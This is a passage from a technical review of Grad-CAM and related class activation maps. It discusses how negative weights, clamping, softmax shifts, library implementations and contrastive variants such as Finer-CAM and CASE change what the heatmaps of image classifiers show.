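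Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because a covered patch introduces edges of its own and the result depends on the patch's size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide for "tiger cat" and preferred 35, as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Some disagreement between the maps may therefore come from flaws in the occlusion map. Selvaraju and colleagues also report a much higher correlation, 0.60, for a network that answers questions about images.

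The test is least informative about negative evidence. The occlusion map shows that covering some regions of the cat and dog photograph raised the score for "tiger cat", and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that these regions may indicate other, confusing classes. The Grad-CAM map has no negative values to compare with these regions. Correlating the occlusion map with the negated map would have been a direct test, but they do not report doing so.

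### The airliner image

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat and dog photograph in ways too small for people to notice but calculated to mislead VGG-16. The network then classified the image as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from about 0.4 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for these two classes still located the dog and the cat.

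The original paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation, which is true of its localization. But a user who saw only the boxer map might well conclude from the bright patch on the dog that the network had recognized a boxer. A bright map does not show that the network predicted the class, or even gave it more than a tiny probability.

In softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their class scores, so the probabilities for the altered image imply that "airliner" scored about 46 points higher than "boxer" and 37 higher than "tiger cat". Grad-CAM doesn't use the airliner score to compute the boxer map, and rescaling the map hides how weak the support for "boxer" is. Rescaled maps also can't show that "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as probable as "boxer".

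In the later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues add maps for the two classes that the network now ranks highest, "airliner" and "space shuttle". Both maps seem to highlight the background. Anyone who judged the classes by how sensible their heatmaps looked would have chosen the two animals over the network's top two classes.

A map's highest value before rescaling can help show whether a class is present in the image. In a test on the five highest-ranked classes for each image, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a class as absent if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Otherwise, the map's brightest point had to fall on an object of that class. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP. The test would not work with rescaled maps.

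## Bird photographs and feature maps with negative weights

Eriksson and colleagues' maps did not show whether the negative areas in photographs of single birds lie on the background or the bird. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) measured where feature maps with negative weights respond in trained networks.

Bae and colleagues studied weakly supervised object localization, the task of drawing a box around an object using a network trained with only image labels. Boxes drawn from CAM heatmaps are often too small, enclosing a monkey's head, for example, instead of the whole monkey. The researchers traced part of this problem to feature maps with negative weights.

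### Negative weights on the object itself

The networks in these experiments have the head that CAM requires, and their activations are never negative, so a feature map with a negative weight cannot raise the class score. Bae and colleagues reasoned that such a map should respond outside the object, but it often responded on the object, especially on parts that matter less for recognizing it, such as the monkey's body.

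To find out how common this was, they built two maps for the correct class of each image, one from the feature maps with positive weights and one from those with negative weights. They measured how much the activated area in each map overlapped the labelled box. The two distributions of overlap were almost identical on both CUB-200, the bird dataset, and ImageNet.

Bae and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between classes. In their example, one filter responds to the bodies of cats and another to their heads, and both have positive weights for "cat" and negative weights for "dog". Because dogs' bodies look like cats' bodies, the first filter also responds to a dog's body, which lowers the score for "dog".

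Bird species resemble one another far more than cats resemble dogs. Birds share feathers and wings, so few filters can respond to one species alone. A filter for pale bellies might have a positive weight for some species and a negative weight for others, but it would respond to a pale belly in both cases. This fits the large negative areas that Eriksson and colleagues reported, although those were totals over all feature maps.

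Bae and colleagues write that feature maps with negative weights for the correct class would ideally not respond at all. This would help with drawing boxes, but it is too strict a requirement for a classifier. Suppose a filter has a weight of −0.1 for the correct species and −2 for its closest rival. Its response to the bird lowers both scores, but it lowers the rival's much more, which helps the network classify the bird correctly.

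### Better boxes from the same network

The remedy that Bae and colleagues propose is negative weight clamping, which replaces every negative weight by zero when the program draws the map:

$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k \max(w_k^c, 0)\,A_{ij}^k$$

They also based the threshold for the box on the map's 90th percentile instead of its maximum, because one very bright spot can raise the maximum and shrink the box. The table shows the share of correct boxes for VGG-16 when the program is given the correct class, using the ImageNet challenge's overlap rule.

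| Method | CUB-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 53.68% | 59.65% |
| Clamped weights | 64.30% | 60.44% |
| Percentile threshold | 65.90% | 62.08% |
| Both changes | 76.42% | 62.77% |

The network classified 69.95% of the bird photographs correctly in all four cases, because both changes come after it computes its scores. Clamping alone improved box accuracy on birds by more than ten percentage points. As with absolute gradients, the better boxes are not evidence that the map is more faithful.

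Bae and colleagues did not see clamping brighten the background, as it could have if the negative weights had been suppressing it. The feature maps with positive weights respond mostly on the object, and strongly enough there that the background stays well below the threshold.

On ImageNet, clamping gained less than one point. Bae and colleagues suggest that distinguishing bird species depends on smaller details, which leaves more of the object for clamping to recover. They also point out that many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but have only one label. In those photographs, feature maps with negative weights tend to respond to objects of other classes, so removing them helps less. This partly supports Selvaraju and colleagues' guess about negative values. In the photograph of the boxer and the tiger cat, evidence against one animal may well lie on the other, but in a photograph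 of a lone warbler, much of the evidence against the warbler's class probably lies on the bird itself.

In the three-map network, clamping hides evidence against "cat". Setting the negative weight of $A^2$ to zero gives the same weighted sum for "cat" as Threshold-Grad-CAM gave before its threshold, with 8 in both top cells. Raising the 8 in $A^2$ to 80 lowers the cat score from 2.5 to −15.5 but doesn't change the clamped heatmap.

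### Heatmaps from one sign at a time

In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) studied three newer convolutional networks with unusually large filters: ConvNeXt (7 by 7 positions), RepLKNet (up to 31 by 31) and SLaK (beyond 51 by 51). For each network, they drew one heatmap from the feature maps with positive weights and another from those with negative weights, and scored the boxes from each heatmap separately. Their score, MaxBoxAcc, is the percentage of images with a correct box at the best brightness threshold.

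| Network | ImageNet, positive weights | ImageNet, negative weights | CUB-200, positive weights | CUB-200, negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79 | 30.9 |

For ConvNeXt and SLaK, the sign of the weights made almost no difference to the averages, so a feature map's activation on the bird did not indicate whether its weight was positive or negative. The two heatmaps could have equal averages and still succeed on different photographs. But Yasuki and Taki also show examples in which the heatmaps look alike, and conclude that the two patterns of activation are strongly aligned.

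A heatmap can look normal even when negatively weighted maps cancel much of the positive contribution, if both are active in the same places. Suppose the positively weighted maps add up to 10 at the top left and 5 at the top right, and the negatively weighted maps subtract 8 and 4. The totals are 2 and 1, which rescale to 1 and 0.5, the same values as without the negative weights. The rescaled heatmap therefore doesn't show that four fifths of the positive contribution was cancelled.

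RepLKNet is an exception. Yasuki and Taki found that far fewer of its feature maps with negative weights were active, which they consider a good state for a classifier. Its heatmaps from positive weights still scored almost the same on ImageNet as ConvNeXt's, so a user can't assume that one network's pattern of negative evidence holds for another, even if both produce good boxes.

### Could the ConvNeXt activations be negative?

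Unlike Bae and colleagues' networks, ConvNeXt can produce negative activations, because its blocks end by adding their output to their input, with no ReLU afterwards. A negative activation would reverse the effect of a negative weight.

Yasuki and Taki gave ConvNeXt, SLaK and RepLKNet random weights, ran 100 bird photographs through each network and recorded the mean of every feature map. ConvNeXt's means were spread evenly on either side of zero, SLaK's were also centred on zero, and RepLKNet's were mostly positive. A feature map with a negative mean must contain some negative activations. Training may change the distribution, but nothing in ConvNeXt's design forces the activations to become positive.

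This leaves two ways to read the score of 61.2. If the activations on the object are positive, multiplying them by negative weights makes the object the darkest part of the map. The program must then reverse the map before drawing a box, and the result means that evidence against the class lies on the object. If the activations on the object are negative, the products are positive, so the object is bright without any reversal and the feature maps with negative weights support the class.

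Yasuki and Taki do not say whether they reversed the maps. If they did not, that could also explain RepLKNet's low scores, because an unreversed map with positive activations would be dark on the object and produce a bad box. But their examples show few active feature maps with negative weights in RepLKNet, which favours their explanation. Adding up the products of weight and activation inside the labelled boxes would show which explanation is right for all three networks.

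Under both readings, where a feature map responds in ConvNeXt and SLaK does not indicate whether its weight is positive or negative. The stronger claim, that parts of a bird lower the score for its own species, depends on Bae and colleagues' measurements.

Yasuki and Taki's best result on birds shows that a good box depends little on evidence for a class. They computed the first principal component of RepLKNet's feature maps, the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. This pattern doesn't use the class weights, so a photograph gets the same box whichever species is chosen. Its sign is arbitrary, so the program treats the edge of the picture as background. The boxes were correct for 93.6% of the photographs, compared with 90.99% for their best CAM result.

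### Grad-CAM++ and positive derivatives

Clamping removes negative weights after the network has learned them. *Grad-CAM++* (2018), a popular successor to Grad-CAM, removes negative local derivatives before averaging. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues designed it to produce heatmaps that cover whole objects and include every object of the class when a photograph contains several.

They blame the plain average for the gaps and illustrate this with an invented example of three feature maps, each with 80 positions. An activation is 1 where the filter's pattern is present and 0 elsewhere, and they assume the local derivative has the same values. The patterns occupy 15, 4 and 2 positions, so the gradient weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM therefore draws the smallest pattern 7.5 times more faintly than the largest, although the derivative is 1 wherever either is present.

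Grad-CAM++ replaces the average by a weighted sum:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

The coefficient $a_{ij}^{kc}$ can differ from position to position. In the example, it is 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 at the active positions of the three maps, so each map has a weight of 1 and all three patterns are equally bright.

The example depends on the derivative being zero wherever the pattern is absent. With global average pooling and a linear head, the derivative is the same at every position, so averaging it does not favour large patterns. Bae and colleagues describe the opposite bias in such a network. One of their feature maps covers a bird's head and another its body. The head map has a mean of 2.5 and a weight of 0.04, while the body map has a mean of 9.9 and a weight of 0.01, so they add 0.100 and 0.099 to the class score. Their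 highest activations are similar, at 64.7 and 59.2. After weighting, however, the head peaks at about 2.6 and the body at about 0.6, so the head looks over four times as bright even though the two maps raise the score by almost the same amount.

The Grad-CAM++ example also does not justify the ReLU in the formula, because the example contains no negative derivatives. Chattopadhyay and colleagues include the ReLU because they want the weights to reflect features that increase the output rather than suppress it.

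Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that this ReLU accounts for most of the difference between the two methods. The usual formula for the coefficient simplifies to

$$a_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^k\sum_{p,q} A_{pq}^k}$$

where $g_{ij}^k$ is the local derivative and the sum is the total activation of the map. In VGG-16, the second term in the denominator was usually small. For one sample image, most coefficients lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they also clustered around one half over 10,000 photographs. A constant factor of one half disappears when the program rescales the heatmap. What remains is Grad-CAM with negative derivatives set to zero before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+.

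They compared the methods on 4,219 photographs for which VGG-16 gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the less highlighted parts, and ran the network again. On average, the correct class had a probability 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with Grad-CAM+. The ratio of Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM+ was 1.06. When they computed the heatmaps from derivatives of the probability instead of the class score, the three ratios were 1.27, 1.25 and 1.01.

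The two methods are therefore nearly interchangeable when the derivatives come from the probability. With derivatives of the class score, which Grad-CAM is supposed to use, the averages are still close, but individual photographs often differ. The ratios spread by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so calling the methods "equivalent" slightly overstates their similarity in this case.

The test also favours heatmaps that cover more of the picture. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and preserve the full probability, while explaining nothing. Higher probabilities are good evidence that the positive-only maps retain more of what the network needs to recognize the object, but they don't show that each bright region raised the class score.

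Lerma and Lucas also found faults in the derivation of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients. It treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations, and it relies on a single equation per class to determine many unknowns. The coefficients' denominator can also come close to zero, and some coefficients exceeded a million in size. But these extremes should not affect a heatmap for VGG-16. Its activations are not negative, so the denominator can approach zero only where the local derivative is negative, and there the ReLU multiplies the coefficient by zero.

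The positive-only methods discard evidence against the class. Suppose the local derivatives in one feature map are 3, −5, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of −0.5, whereas Grad-CAM+ discards the −5 and gives it a weight of 0.75. With Grad-CAM+, the map therefore brightens the heatmap wherever it is active, including at the position where the derivative was −5. If activations are non-negative, the weighted sum can't be negative at any position, so the final ReLU removes nothing, and a negated map made with the same weights would be blank for every photograph and every class.

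Lerma and Lucas mention one justification for discarding negative derivatives: these derivatives mark features of another class, such as a cat when the user is looking for a dog. The bird experiments undermine this justification, because the features with negative derivatives may belong to the bird itself.

### One network, several pictures

Lerma and Lucas found that some implementations called "Grad-CAM" actually use the positive-only version, which discards negative derivatives. The common packages also differ in how they treat negative totals.

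According to Captum's *Layer Attribution* reference page, the library's Grad-CAM function returns the weighted sum, including any negative values, and applies the final ReLU only if the user sets `relu_attributions` to true. Captum's general algorithm overview describes the ReLU as part of the method, so a user who reads only the overview may not expect negative values in the output.

The package pytorch-grad-cam handles negative derivatives and negative totals separately. In a modified copy of its main class on Hugging Face, each method supplies its own function for the weights, so the treatment of negative derivatives depends on the method the user selects. The shared code then adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. An optional smoothing step replaces the sum with a projection onto the first principal component. The sign of that component is arbitrary, so setting negative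 values to zero afterwards could remove the object instead of the background.

The Keras example by fchollet keeps derivatives of both signs, as in the original method. MathWorks' page for MATLAB's *gradCAM* function does not specify how it handles negative derivatives or negative totals, but does specify that it differentiates the network's final layer by default. In a classifier that layer is often softmax, in which case the default map explains the probability instead of the class score.

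MathWorks recommends taking the feature maps from the last ReLU layer for most tasks, but its Grad-CAM function defaults to the last layer whose output still has positions in space or time. In the documentation's example with recordings of Japanese vowels, the default is a normalization layer that comes after the last ReLU and can output negative activations.

The formula published in *G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also mishandles signs. *G-CAME* adapts Grad-CAM to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. It multiplies each feature map by its gradient weight, separates the positive products from the negative ones, and subtracts the negative group from the positive group. But the negative products are already below zero, so subtracting them adds brightness. As written, the formula displays evidence against the class as evidence for it, much like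 the version with absolute gradients in the original Grad-CAM experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues' localization tests could not reveal the problem, because G-CAME multiplies each map by a mask centred on the detected object, which would keep the brightness near the object whatever the signs of the weights. The brightest point of G-CAME's heatmap fell inside the correct box in 98% of cases, compared with 86% for D-RISE, a method that covers parts of the image at random.

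The table shows the three-map network's rescaled heatmap for "cat" under five procedures, all applied to the same activations and weights. It leaves out G-CAME's mask.

| Procedure | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Positive derivatives only | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| G-CAME's subtraction | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
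| Derivatives of the probability, no ReLU, min-max rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The top right ranges from completely dark to the brightest place in the picture, although its net contribution to the cat score is always zero. Grad-CAM++ differs from the positive-only version here because individual feature maps contribute much more to the score than they typically do in VGG-16. For $A^1$, the second term in the denominator is 4, so the map's coefficient is 1/6 rather than close to 1/2. For $A^2$, the denominator is zero, and the table shows the result if the program then leaves the map out.

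In the last row, min-max rescaling changes the lowest total, −12 at the top right, to 0, which puts the empty bottom right at half brightness. Kim (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, points out that the field has no standard way of rescaling these maps. Two users who both report "Grad-CAM" could therefore publish different pictures with no mistake in their code.

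Negative weights can also produce a blank heatmap. On PyTorch Forums' *GradCam* page, a user got a heatmap of zeros. Someone replied that the derivatives for the chosen class might be mostly negative and recommended inspecting the activations and derivatives separately. That check would also distinguish a feature map that did not respond from one that responded strongly and lowered the score.

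## Evidence for a class or for one class over another

A feature map with a negative weight for a class can still help the network predict that class if it lowers a competing class's score by more. If it lowers every class's score equally, the prediction stays the same.

### Different weights, identical predictions

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount $t$ to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^t$, which cancels:

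$$\frac{\exp(y^c+t)}{\sum_m \exp(y^m+t)} = \frac{e^t\exp(y^c)}{e^t\sum_m \exp(y^m)} = P_c$$

Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every class's weight for feature map $k$ adds $\delta F^k$ to each score, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But it also adds $\delta A^k$ to the grid for each class, and it can change the sign of the weight.

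In the three-map network, adding 1.5 to both classes' weights for $A^2$ changes its cat weight from −1 to 0.5 and its dog weight from 2 to 3.5. The mean of $A^2$ is 2, so both scores rise by 3, to 5.5 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is still 62%, but its grid changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&12\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right, which was dark because two contributions cancelled, is now the hottest place in the cat heatmap. The dog grid gains the same 12 there, so the difference between the two grids is still the grid of the single-output "cat rather than dog" network:

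$$M^{\text{cat}} - M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}12&-12\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting $A^2$ raises the raw cat score from 2.5 to 4.5 in the original network and lowers it from 5.5 to 4.5 in the altered one, so a user who looks only at that score can't tell which sign is right. In both networks, however, the dog score falls to −2 and the probability of "cat" rises above 99%.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the derivatives of a single class score are "meaningless on their own". They list the Grad-CAM paper among work that relies on these derivatives. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, changed a trained VGG-19 so that its probabilities stayed the same but its Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to an unrelated part of the image.

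Ordinary training makes these cases less likely. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its derivative with respect to a class score is $P_c - 1$ for the correct class and $P_c$ for every other class, and these derivatives sum to zero. A step of plain gradient descent therefore cannot change a feature map's average weight across all classes. Training usually starts from small random weights that average about zero, and the common practice of weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls the average closer to zero.

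If the weights for every feature map average zero across the classes, then the classes' grids also average zero at every position. Subtracting that average from a class's grid changes nothing, so the ordinary map already compares the class with the average of all classes. Similarly, Eriksson and colleagues found that subtracting the average map of the other species barely changed the Grad-CAM maps in their bird network. They attribute this to the small factor that multiplies each species' map, but weights that average about zero would also explain it.

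However, users rarely want to compare a class with the average class. Someone who wants to know why a network answered "tiger cat" instead of "boxer" learns little from comparing "tiger cat" with a thousand classes, including airliners and bookshops.

### Derivatives taken after softmax

One way to compare a class with its likely rivals is to differentiate its probability instead of its score. The chain rule gives

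$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = P_c \sum_{m\neq c} P_m\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

Each bracket subtracts one class's derivative from another's, so anything added equally to every class's derivative cancels. The factor $P_m$ gives likely rivals more influence than unlikely ones. Grad-CAM's averaging and adding preserve this structure. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that the map before ReLU is a sum of differences between the class's ordinary map and each rival's, weighted by the same factors $P_m$.

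With two classes, only one difference remains. For "cat", it is the grid of 12, −12, 2 and 0, multiplied by $P_{\text{cat}}P_{\text{dog}}$, which is about 0.235. The change to the weights of $A^2$ does not affect the result.

However, this factor shrinks as the network becomes more certain. It is about 0.01 when the probability of "cat" is 99%, and it approaches zero as the probability approaches 1. Rescaling the map would restore its brightness in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can be large relative to such small numbers. Some programs also add a small constant to the divisor, which keeps a map with tiny values dark. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives an example in which ResNet-18 assigned "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The map computed from the class score highlighted the animal, but the map computed from the probability did not.

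That paper's remedy is to differentiate the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability. This prevents the map from vanishing but brings back the dependence on arbitrary shifts. In the three-map network, the value at the top right would be −4.5 with the original weights and 7.5 with the altered ones. After ReLU, the first is dark and the second has 60% of full brightness.

A better remedy follows from a formula by Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, the paper that Eriksson and colleagues tried to reproduce:

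$$M^c - \sum_{m\neq c}\frac{P_m}{1-P_c}\,M^m$$

The fractions add up to one, so this is the class's map minus a weighted average of its rivals' maps. Dividing the probability's map by $P_c(1-P_c)$, the factor that causes the problem, gives the same result. A program can compute the fractions from the rivals' scores alone, so they remain accurate even when $P_c$ is almost 1.

Using the logarithm of the probability alone would not help. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) reports that, in preliminary tests, Grad-CAM maps from the probability and from its logarithm were barely distinguishable. This is expected because the derivatives differ only by a factor of $1/P_c$, which is the same at every position. Lerma and Lucas generally favour derivatives of the probability, but accept that Grad-CAM may do better with class scores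 because of the vanishing derivatives.

Eriksson and colleagues compared both kinds of map on bird photographs for which a second species was also plausible. They kept only the region with positive values, or only the region with negative values, and blurred the rest, using the same number of blurred pixels for both kinds of map. They then measured how the network divided its probability between the two most likely species.

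| Species and region kept | Share before blurring | Map from class score | Map from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest, positive region | 71.2% | 74.7% | 85.8% |
| Likeliest, negative region | 71.2% | 42.8% | 27.1% |
| Second, positive region | 28.8% | 46.1% | 75.9% |
| Second, negative region | 28.8% | 40.2% | 19.9% |

In the last row, where only the region that supposedly counted against the second species remained, that species' share rose to 40.2% with the ordinary map. Blurring could account for part of the rise, because blurring most of a bird probably pushes the shares towards 50% whatever region remains. With the map from the probability, the share fell to 19.9% despite that tendency.

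The test measures a preference between two species, so it suits maps that compare classes. It provides good evidence that an ordinary map is a poor guide to that preference, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresents the raw score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that CAM-type methods tended to perform better when explaining probabilities.

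### A second head for the heatmap

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh keep the single-class map but change the classifier behind it. They describe two distortions, both caused by adding a constant to every class's weight for a feature map. In "additive logit shift", the constant brightens or dims the heatmap. In "sign collapse", the constant is negative and large enough to turn positive weights negative, which makes highlighted regions vanish.

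Their remedy is to copy the network's head, give the copy new weights and train it while the rest of the network stays fixed. The new head has a separate sigmoid output for each class, which gives the probability that the class is present. Each sigmoid depends only on its own class's score, so adding a constant to every score would change the probabilities. The original head still chooses the class, but the heatmap comes from the new head, with negative weights set to zero.

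The table shows their results on ImageNet, as the percentage of photographs for which both the class and the box were correct.

| Network and method | Original head | New head, all weights | New head, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 43.13% | 40.12% | 43.14% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 37.04% | 43.24% | 44.68% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 47.69% | 39.82% | 49.44% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 41.14% | 41.11% | 40.34% |

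Grad-CAM improved by more than seven points on VGG-16 but got slightly worse on ResNet-50. On InceptionV3, CAM rose from 42.16% to 44.11%, while Grad-CAM fell from 34.57% to 33.72%.

The middle column tests the new head more directly. In that column, CAM did worse than with the original head on both networks, by almost eight points on ResNet-50, and it improved only after clamping. Only Grad-CAM on VGG-16 improved substantially without clamping. Oh and Noh did not clamp the original head's weights for comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement requires a new head. Clamping also seems at odds with the paper's aim of restoring the signs of the weights, since the finished heatmap contains no negative evidence.

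A more basic objection is that the new head is a different classifier. It shares the original head's feature maps, but its weights play no part in the prediction that the heatmap accompanies. Oh and Noh don't report the new head's accuracy, so it is unclear how often it would agree with the original. In their tests, they also tried giving positive and negative examples equal weight in training, instead of weighting positives 999 times as heavily. The Grad-CAM result on VGG-16 fell from 44.68% to 9.28%, although the network's predictions were exactly the same in both cases.

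The new head arguably reveals what information the feature maps contain about a class, which is useful for drawing boxes and perhaps for finding out whether a network has learned to detect something. But it cannot recover the "true" signs of the original weights, because the original probabilities don't determine them. The new signs also depend on comparisons between classes, because the new head learns to separate each class from all the others in the training set. A feature shared by many of those other classes could therefore easily get a negative weight.

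### Maps for the two likeliest classes

If a network gives two classes similar scores, a user might expect their heatmaps to differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether they do, using images that each network classified correctly from random samples of 1,000. For each image, they made heatmaps for the two most likely classes and measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

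On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed the test with DenseNet but failed with ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. The p-values for ResNet and VGG rounded to 1, which in a one-sided test like this means that the overlaps were mostly above 50%.

On DenseNet, Grad-CAM passed at the last convolutional layer but failed at the normalization layer just before the pooling. Williamson and colleagues attribute the pass to the convolutional layer's sparse and selective features, since fewer than 20 of its feature maps were active for a typical class. But that layer of DenseNet-201 produces only 32 feature maps, while the classifier uses 1,920, so the heatmaps that passed left out most of the classifier's input.

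Heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily without being faulty. Two breeds of dog share most of their features, so a map that shows what raised each score should highlight those features for both. The overlap can also change while the predictions stay the same. In the original three-map network, the cat heatmap peaks at the top left and the dog heatmap at the top right. After the change to the weights of $A^2$, both peak at the top right.

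The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, also called CASE, starts from the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one. It averages the derivatives of their scores to get $\bar g$, and then removes from the chosen class's derivatives $g$ whatever lies in the same direction:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. To check faithfulness, Williamson and colleagues hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM. The difference was not statistically significant on any network. CASE thus produces more distinct maps, but this test did not show that its bright regions matter more to the prediction than Grad-CAM's.

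Its formula also differs from a comparison of two scores in an important way. With "dog" as the only comparison class in the three-map network, the weights 2, −1 and 1 for "cat" become 1.2, 0.6 and 1, and the grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.8&9.6\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The brightest place is now the top right, where the evidence favours "dog". The cat and dog weights point in largely opposite directions, so CASE subtracts a negative multiple of the dog weights, which means adding 0.8 times those weights. Classes that a network often confuses probably have more similar weights, and if so, the subtraction works as intended for them. But the map still depends on arbitrary shifts. With the altered weights for $A^2$, the top left would have 64% of full brightness instead of 50%.

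### Subtracting the score of a similar class

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use simple subtraction. They compute Grad-CAM from the difference between the score of the chosen class $c$ and that of a similar class $d$, so the gradient weight of each feature map becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. When $\gamma$ is 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. When it is 1, the result is the map of the difference between the two scores, and any amount added to both classes' weights cancels completely.

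In the main example, a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM draws nearly the same map for the correct species as for the grandala, another blue bird. Both maps highlight the blue body, which raises both scores. Subtracting the grandala's score from the grosbeak's moves the highlight to the wings, whose colour distinguishes the two species. The method needs only the weights for the grandala class, not a photograph of a grandala.

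The default strength is 0.6, with the results averaged over the three most similar classes. At this strength, 40% of any shared shift remains. For "cat" in the three-map network, the value at the top right is −7.2 with the original weights and −2.4 with the altered ones. ReLU sets both to zero, so the heatmap stays the same. If the weights had changed by 3 instead of 1.5, the value would have been +2.4 and the corner would have appeared in the heatmap.

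To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap and measured how much more the probability of the chosen class fell than the probability of the most similar class. This relative drop was consistently but only slightly larger for Finer-CAM than for Grad-CAM. It was 0.192 versus 0.174 on Birds-525 (525 bird species), 0.112 versus 0.101 on CUB-200, and 0.060 versus 0.055 on a dataset of car models.

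The result depended on which class was subtracted. On Birds-525, subtracting only the second most likely class gave 0.198, the third gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, the same as subtracting none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second class directly optimizes the relative drop. When they measured only the chosen class's probability as they removed more pixels, Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM were almost equal.

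The supplement to *Finer-CAM* says that the feature maps come from a vision transformer, so their activations may be negative, and a weight's sign alone doesn't show which class a feature map is evidence for. The supplement also shows reversed comparisons, which are the negated map for a pair of classes. They subtract the chosen class's score from the rival's and so highlight the rival's traits in the photograph.

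The subtraction has to come before ReLU and rescaling. Subtracting the finished dog heatmap from the finished cat heatmap would lose the −4 at the top left of the dog grid. That value is evidence against "dog", so it is part of why the network scores "cat" higher. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps gave noisy results.

### Choosing a map for the question

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?", and *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* distinguishes that question from the "Why P?" of ordinary Grad-CAM. The table lists the slightly larger set of questions that the maps in this section answer. Its last column shows whether adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature map can change the result.

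| Map | Question it suits | Changed by a shared shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Grad-CAM | What raised this class's raw score? | Yes |
| Difference between two scores | What favoured this class over one particular rival? | No |
| Derivative of the probability | What favoured this class over its likely rivals together? | No |
| Finer-CAM at strength 0.6 | Which details favoured this class over similar ones? | Partly |
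| CASE | What supports this class in ways unrelated to the classes it is confused with? | Yes |
| New sigmoid head | What would a separate yes-or-no classifier use to recognize this class? | No |

For a softmax classifier, the difference between two class scores is usually the best quantity to differentiate when the user can name the rival class. If the network has a linear head, the resulting grid before ReLU accounts for one class's lead over the other, apart from the difference between their biases. The derivative of the class probability is more convenient when there are several plausible rivals, unless the network is almost certain of its answer.

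Comparing two classes leaves out the evidence they share. If fur raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them, although it may be why both score higher than "airliner". A user who wants to know why the network classified the image as an animal needs a comparison with a class without fur, such as "airliner".

Some networks instead give each class its own sigmoid output, so that several labels can apply to one image. Each label's probability then depends only on its own score, and adding the same amount to every score changes every probability. An ordinary Grad-CAM map of a label's score therefore applies directly to the network's answer for that label.

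## Networks that treat each location differently

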